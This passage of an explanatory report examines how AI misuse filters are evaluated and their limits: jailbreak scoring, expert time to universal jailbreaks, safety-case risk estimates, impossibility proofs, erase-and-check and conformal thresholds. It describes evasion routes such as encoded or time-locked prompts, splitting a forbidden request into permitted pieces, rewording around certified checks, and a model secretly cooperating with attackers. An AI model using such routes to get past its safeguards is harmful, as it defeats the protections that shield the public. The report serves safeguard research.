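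The proposal published in June includes no method for combining the four scores. Suppose each runs from 1 to 4. A jailbreak that lets experts carry out many new kinds of attack, but is hard to find and use, might score 4, 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 10. One that anybody can copy from a website to get help with a single minor task might score 1, 1, 4 and 4, also for a total of 10. Adding the scores would give them the same rating, although a well-funded group could do serious damage with the first and hardly anyone could with the second.

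Scores also change with time. Discoverability can go from lowest to highest in an afternoon if someone posts the technique. Capability gain falls as other models catch up, even if the jailbreak still works as well as before. A developer would therefore need to rescore old findings. It would help if someone else did the scoring, since a low score means less work for the developer.

Anthropic published an early draft of the framework after the model's return, along with a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are and aren't meant to block. The list may be as useful as the scores, because without it outsiders who get an answer from the model can't tell whether they have defeated a safeguard or asked for something the safeguard was meant to allow. Anthropic also opened a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity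 jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that staff had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply. For one leading model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that worked on requests for help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and a newly invented technique.

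This roughly 40-fold increase is real progress, but it comes from two models in one of the best-protected domains. The institute found much less improvement elsewhere. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that defeating safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In a public competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in their robustness. The institute concludes that protection depends mainly on how much work a company puts into safeguards.

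The figures for 2026 concern cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful requests are harder to separate. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

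According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute again found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The attacks seemed to leave the model's skills intact, whereas many disguises make a model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

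A few weeks later, FAR.AI's software found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test that cost an estimated $14,000 at most. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses the institute reported, and because the institute's experts can invent techniques, while FAR.AI's software recombined old ones. A developer who quoted only the automated test would give a much more reassuring picture than one who quoted both.

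The number of hours needed to defeat a filter is a more useful measure than a success rate because an attacker has to spend that time. But if the first person to find a technique publishes it, everyone else needs only minutes. The institute also warns that its measure doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

### From test results to an acceptable risk

A company that has a list of weaknesses and the hours each took to find still has to decide whether to release the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step procedure.

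1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep attackers from getting access and any that maintain the protection over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either doing some of the testing or checking the results.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear after release.
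5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1, and let others criticise the reasoning.

The first step would have helped in June. If Anthropic and the government had already agreed which attackers and tasks the classifiers had to stop, they could have judged Amazon's report against that agreement.

The argument required in step 5 is called a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. The simplest safety case is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep people from exploiting it.

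Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through such an argument for an imaginary company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The company wants to show that its assistant adds less than some amount T to the expected harm from one kind of attack. The case covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the company records how many each tester has succeeded with after each hour of work. It measures account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts would have little time left for finding jailbreaks. Suppose a tester works for 20 hours and does things that would have led to three bans. If another team has found that getting a new account takes ten hours, the company counts the tester's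 effort as 50 hours.

The next step is to convert effort into risk. In simplified form, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

R = Σ_t n(t) × s(t)

where n(t) is the number of people willing to spend time t on an attempt and s(t) is their chance of success. A safeguard lowers s(t) because time spent on getting past it is time not spent on the attack. The numbers below are invented.

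| Time people will spend | People per year | Success with no assistant | With unguarded assistant | With guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Without the assistant, there would be 0.13 successful attacks per year. The unguarded assistant would add 0.73 per year, and the guarded one would add 0.13. If the company's limit is 0.2 added attacks per year, it can release the guarded assistant.

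Clymer and colleagues also require the company to keep testing after release and to act before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the assistant is in effect unguarded until the company repairs the filter. In the table, one month in that state brings the year's total increase up by 0.05 to 0.18, which is within the limit, and a second month takes it over the limit, to 0.23. A filter that is easier to defeat but quick to repair can therefore be safer than a stronger one that takes a long time to fix. The imaginary company retrains its classifiers every 24 hours, and it buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

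The method makes a company state its assumptions, and critics can then dispute them one at a time. Its weakness is that the company can't get the most important numbers by testing the filter and has to ask experts how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. If 20 people instead of 10 were willing to spend a year, the guarded assistant would add 0.23 attacks and exceed the limit, even with the same filter. Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of two about something so rare.

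The claim that testers are at least as skilled as the attackers is also weak. It is reasonable if the attackers are novices working alone, but less so once skilled people share what they find. Both Anthropic's footnote and the British institute's tests show that experts can defeat safeguards that bounty participants did not. The company would need other evidence for the case's separate claim that the assistant poses no risk except by helping novices along the chosen path.

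*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one possible path, and the institute expects developers to adapt it. They could, for instance, set the permitted repair time in advance. Clymer and colleagues use a month but call the figure arbitrary. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to retrain its classifier in June, and Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for nearly all of that time. A company that wants to keep its model running during a repair would have to show that it can finish faster, or that the jailbreak helps attackers too little to matter.

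## What can and cannot be proved about filters

Red-teaming shows only how a filter handled the attacks that testers tried. A mathematical proof can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that perfect filters are impossible in some general settings, and that some filters meet narrower guarantees. How far either kind of result applies to a real chatbot depends on its assumptions.

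### Judging text by its meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish two kinds of rule. A syntactic rule concerns the characters in a text, for example that it contains no word from a given list. A semantic rule concerns its meaning, for example that it doesn't explain how to commit a crime. A program can check syntactic rules exactly, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that no program can check semantic rules in general.

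Their first argument is about computer code, which language models often write. Suppose the running shop's chatbot writes a program that searches for a number with some property and deletes the customer database if it finds one. To determine whether the program is harmful, a filter has to determine whether the search ever succeeds. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this kind of question correctly for every program. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to any question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable.

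Undecidability rules out a filter that is right about every program, but a filter can still avoid one kind of error. If it allowed only the programs it could prove harmless, it would never miss a harmful one. It would also block some harmless programs, and the theorem doesn't show how many. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is still hard in practice.

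Later papers extend this argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the alignment of any AI system that can run arbitrary programs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every interaction that complies with a policy. A control layer that required such a certificate would block some compliant interactions rather than miss violations. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses results of this kind to argue against expecting general guarantees, but accepts that these results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

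The second argument of Glukhov and colleagues also covers texts of limited length. They assume that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any forbidden text, there is a code that turns it into a permitted sentence such as "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday". If the user might know that code, the filter has to forbid the sentence about the parcel. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

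This proof is valid, but its assumption is very strong. A code that turns a page of instructions into one short sentence about a parcel would have to contain the instructions, so a user who had the code would learn nothing from the sentence. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the answer in advance. Their result also applies only to filters that read just the answer. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which may contain the instructions for encoding the answer.

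### Permitted pieces that form a forbidden whole

Even a filter that judged every text correctly could fail if it judged each one separately. The shop's software refuses refunds above 100 dollars, but a customer who asks for three refunds of 90 dollars on the same order could get 270. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total per order, but there is no similar way to add up the meanings of separate texts.

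Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the way to combine them. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. If a user requests them in separate conversations, a filter that reads one conversation at a time can't recognise the whole. Monitoring a whole account helps only if it looks at more than flags, because harmless pieces don't produce any.

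The user has to know S and which pieces to request. Every forbidden text consists of letters, but a chatbot that supplies the alphabet doesn't teach anyone how to write the text. The argument is therefore most worrying when users understand the overall plan and need help with its parts. Anthropic's tests for universal jailbreaks focus on novices instead.

Even a filter that permits only two different answers can leak any text, because a choice between two answers carries one bit of information. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 requests. An operator could easily notice that many requests, so this limits what anyone can prove about filters more than it poses a practical danger.

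Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and restrict what each user and tool can access. The strictest option they consider is to allow only inputs and outputs approved in advance. The provider could then, in principle, check every combination, but the model would be little more than a large lookup table.

### Filters with much less computing power than the model

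Most filters are much smaller than the models they guard. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can make a prompt filter useless. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The filter reads only the prompt, runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights.
- It has to accept nearly all prompts from a large and varied collection of harmless ones.
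- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve.

Under these assumptions, there is a model with harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

The standard time-lock puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

s = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The shortcut is to divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is then 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings.

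The proof locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. If a fast filter could recognise these prompts, anyone could use it to learn something about the puzzle without doing the repeated squarings needed to solve it. That would contradict the assumption that time-lock puzzles exist.

The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for a puzzle in every prompt, solve it and obey the hidden request, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore shows that bad cases exist, but not that they are common among real models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by extending it to any filter-based system.

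Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses which seem artificial in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which many people had considered theoretical until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that a filter imposed from outside should work whatever model it guards. One bad model is enough to refute a guarantee for all models, but a company that needs a filter for one particular model doesn't need that guarantee.

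Two further theorems in the 2025 version show that if a model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, even a filter with as much computing power as the model fails. Such cooperation would be deliberate sabotage, which matters most to a company that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust.

The conference version also tested two small guard models on 1,097 published jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34 percent of the original prompts, and between 66 and 88 percent when the researchers disguised them in ways that take some computation to undo. ShieldGemma let through 79 percent of the originals and between 78 and 92 percent of the disguised versions. This is good evidence that small filters handle disguises badly. But these disguises are far easier to undo than a time-lock puzzle, so better training might solve the problem, though it could not overcome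 the limit in the theorem.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a similar limit in existing models. As they let their filters query the models more often, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a fundamental limit because both the filters and the measure of harm used simple keyword rules, and the remaining harm may only reflect the limits of those rules.

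### Whether the theorems cover answers and activations

The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a check on answers. If the model solves the puzzle and then writes dangerous instructions in plain English, the check can read them.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about filtering answers, which holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, shows that the proof uses an unusual definition of harm, constructed together with the model. An answer counts as harmful because it contains a locked message that the filter doesn't have time to open but someone outside does.

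The theorem does not fit well when someone wants instructions for making a weapon, because that person has to be able to read the answer, and usually a filter can then read it too. It is more relevant when harm appears only later, as in the researchers' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an answer filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

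Neither theorem covers a check that reads the model's activations. The model has to solve the puzzle to obey a locked request, so a linear probe might detect the request, just as it might detect one written in cipher. But a probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, which may miss the request, especially if the training data contain nothing like it. Glukhov and colleagues also leave internal representations out of their results, but they doubt that anyone could easily guarantee that such a check is reliable.

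Ball and colleagues conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". In the conference version, they recommend that government auditors have access to a model's weights, and argue that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. The theorems support giving auditors access, since they show that no outside filter can be guaranteed to work for every model. The claim about resources goes further than the proofs, which show that a much weaker filter can fail but don't show that a filter as strong as the model would succeed. A probe also benefits from the model's computation while adding almost none of its own.

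### Guaranteed detection of requests with added text

A guarantee is possible if it covers only certain changes to a prompt. One early kind of automated jailbreak added a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request. In response, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. It runs an ordinary filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check flags the original prompt.

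The proof is that if someone adds up to d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the shop's filter flags "How much ibuprofen should I take before a race?", it will also flag that question followed by any sequence of up to d tokens.

The guarantee takes much more computation when the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. The table shows how many texts the filter has to check for a 100-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens.

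| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

In tests with a small classifier, checking a prompt for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter catches. Llama 2 caught 92 percent of 520 requests, and the small trained classifier caught all 120 of its test requests. The classifier's result is less impressive because its training examples came from the same collection as the test requests. Erase-and-check can't help with a request that the filter misses in its unaltered form. It also creates more chances for false alarms, though with either filter it still accepted at least 97 percent of harmless prompts when checking for tokens added at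 the end.

Attackers can avoid the guarantee by rewording a request instead of adding to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested erase-and-check on attacks whose harm was spread through the whole wording. Removing as much as half of a prompt, 198 tokens on average, made no difference. In the 15.7 percent of records where every shortened version was still unsafe, the method missed 32 percent of the successful jailbreaks. This is consistent with the proof, which applies only if one of the shortened versions matches a harmful request that the filter recognises.

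Newer certificates use random sampling instead of checking every version. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each prompt. Its tests, with 50 prompts per configuration, took about two weeks on eight specialised processors, which is acceptable for research but far too slow for checking live messages.

### Setting a threshold with a guaranteed average miss rate

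Conformal risk control provides a different kind of guarantee and works with any classifier that produces a score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to keep an average error below a chosen limit α. For a filter, the developer collects n harmful cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set. The developer then uses the highest threshold that satisfies

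(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 harmful cases and α = 1 percent, the condition is (misses + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01, so the filter can miss at most nine. Suppose the ninth-lowest score among these cases is 0.31 and the tenth-lowest is 0.34. A threshold of 0.33 then misses nine cases and meets the condition, while a threshold of 0.34 would miss ten.

This works because the next harmful case, if it is of the same kind as the 999, is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 are ranked by score. The filter can miss it only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the new case is itself a miss. This correction matters little for large sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives an example in which 1,000 cases and a limit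 of 10 percent allow an error rate of 9.91 percent on the calibration set.

The correction matters more for small sets. The shop has only 50 forbidden exchanges, so even a threshold that missed none of them would guarantee a miss rate no better than 1/51, or about 2 percent. Its threshold of 0.7 missed five, which gives 6/51, or 11.8 percent. To guarantee 10 percent, the shop would have to lower the threshold until it missed at most four.

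The 1 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. In the example with 999 cases, the threshold's true miss rate would be above 1 percent for nearly half of those sets. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore also describes a stricter method, which keeps the true rate below the limit with high probability. For 95 percent confidence, the developer could allow only four misses among the 999 cases instead of nine. The paper suggests the stricter method for uses where a single failure would be serious.

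Neither version limits false positives. A classifier that gives random scores could meet the 1 percent limit, but only with a threshold so low that it also flagged about 99 percent of harmless messages.

### What the average counts

The same method can limit harmful actions by agents, but what it guarantees depends on what the developer counts. *CORA* (2026) applies it to an agent that operates a phone. With α set to 1 percent, on average no more than 1 percent of the actions the agent carries out on its own should be harmful. This limits the share of those actions that are harmful, not the share of harmful actions that the control misses. If only 0.5 percent of the agent's proposed actions were harmful, a control that allowed everything would meet the limit.

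An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of field. Suppose an agent fills in 900 message fields with an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 payment recipients with an error rate of 9 percent. The overall rate is 0.99 percent, but nearly one payment in eleven would go to the wrong account. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and error limit for each kind of field. Each kind needs enough calibration cases of its own, and the method groups kinds that it can't certify separately.

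The original method also requires that raising the threshold never reduces the error it controls. This is true of misses, but not of every measure a developer might care about. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to measures that don't meet this requirement. The extended guarantee depends on how much the chosen setting changes when the developer adds or removes one case.

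### When new cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration set, and distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose the shop sets its threshold for a 1 percent miss rate with a calibration set that contains no requests about food supplements. If supplement requests later make up 20 percent of the forbidden ones and the classifier misses half of the supplement requests, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8 percent. The formula would still give 1 percent, because it uses only the old data.

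Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average miss rate can exceed α by at most the sum of the distances d between the distribution of each calibration case and that of the new case. With 999 cases, a distance of just 0.1 percent for each adds up to nearly 100 percent, which makes this limit useless. If the cases are independent and all the calibration cases come from the same distribution, the miss rate can't exceed α + d. This is 21 percent in the supplements example, but a developer would have to know d to calculate it.

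A developer who knows how the traffic has changed can correct for it by reweighting the calibration cases. If supplements made up 5 percent of the calibration cases but 20 percent of new ones, each supplement case should count four times as much as before, and every other case about 0.84 times as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the same text would still get the same label. But weighting cannot compensate for a kind of request missing from the calibration set, and attackers who adapt to the filter are likely to produce such requests.

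Erase-and-check can close part of this gap. A developer could use conformal risk control to set the filter's threshold on plain harmful requests, then run that filter inside erase-and-check. If new plain requests resemble the calibration set, the average miss rate stays below α even when attackers insert up to d tokens of their choice in the positions the method covers. The developer would have to measure false positives again, because erase-and-check runs the filter on many versions of every message. The combined guarantee wouldn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.
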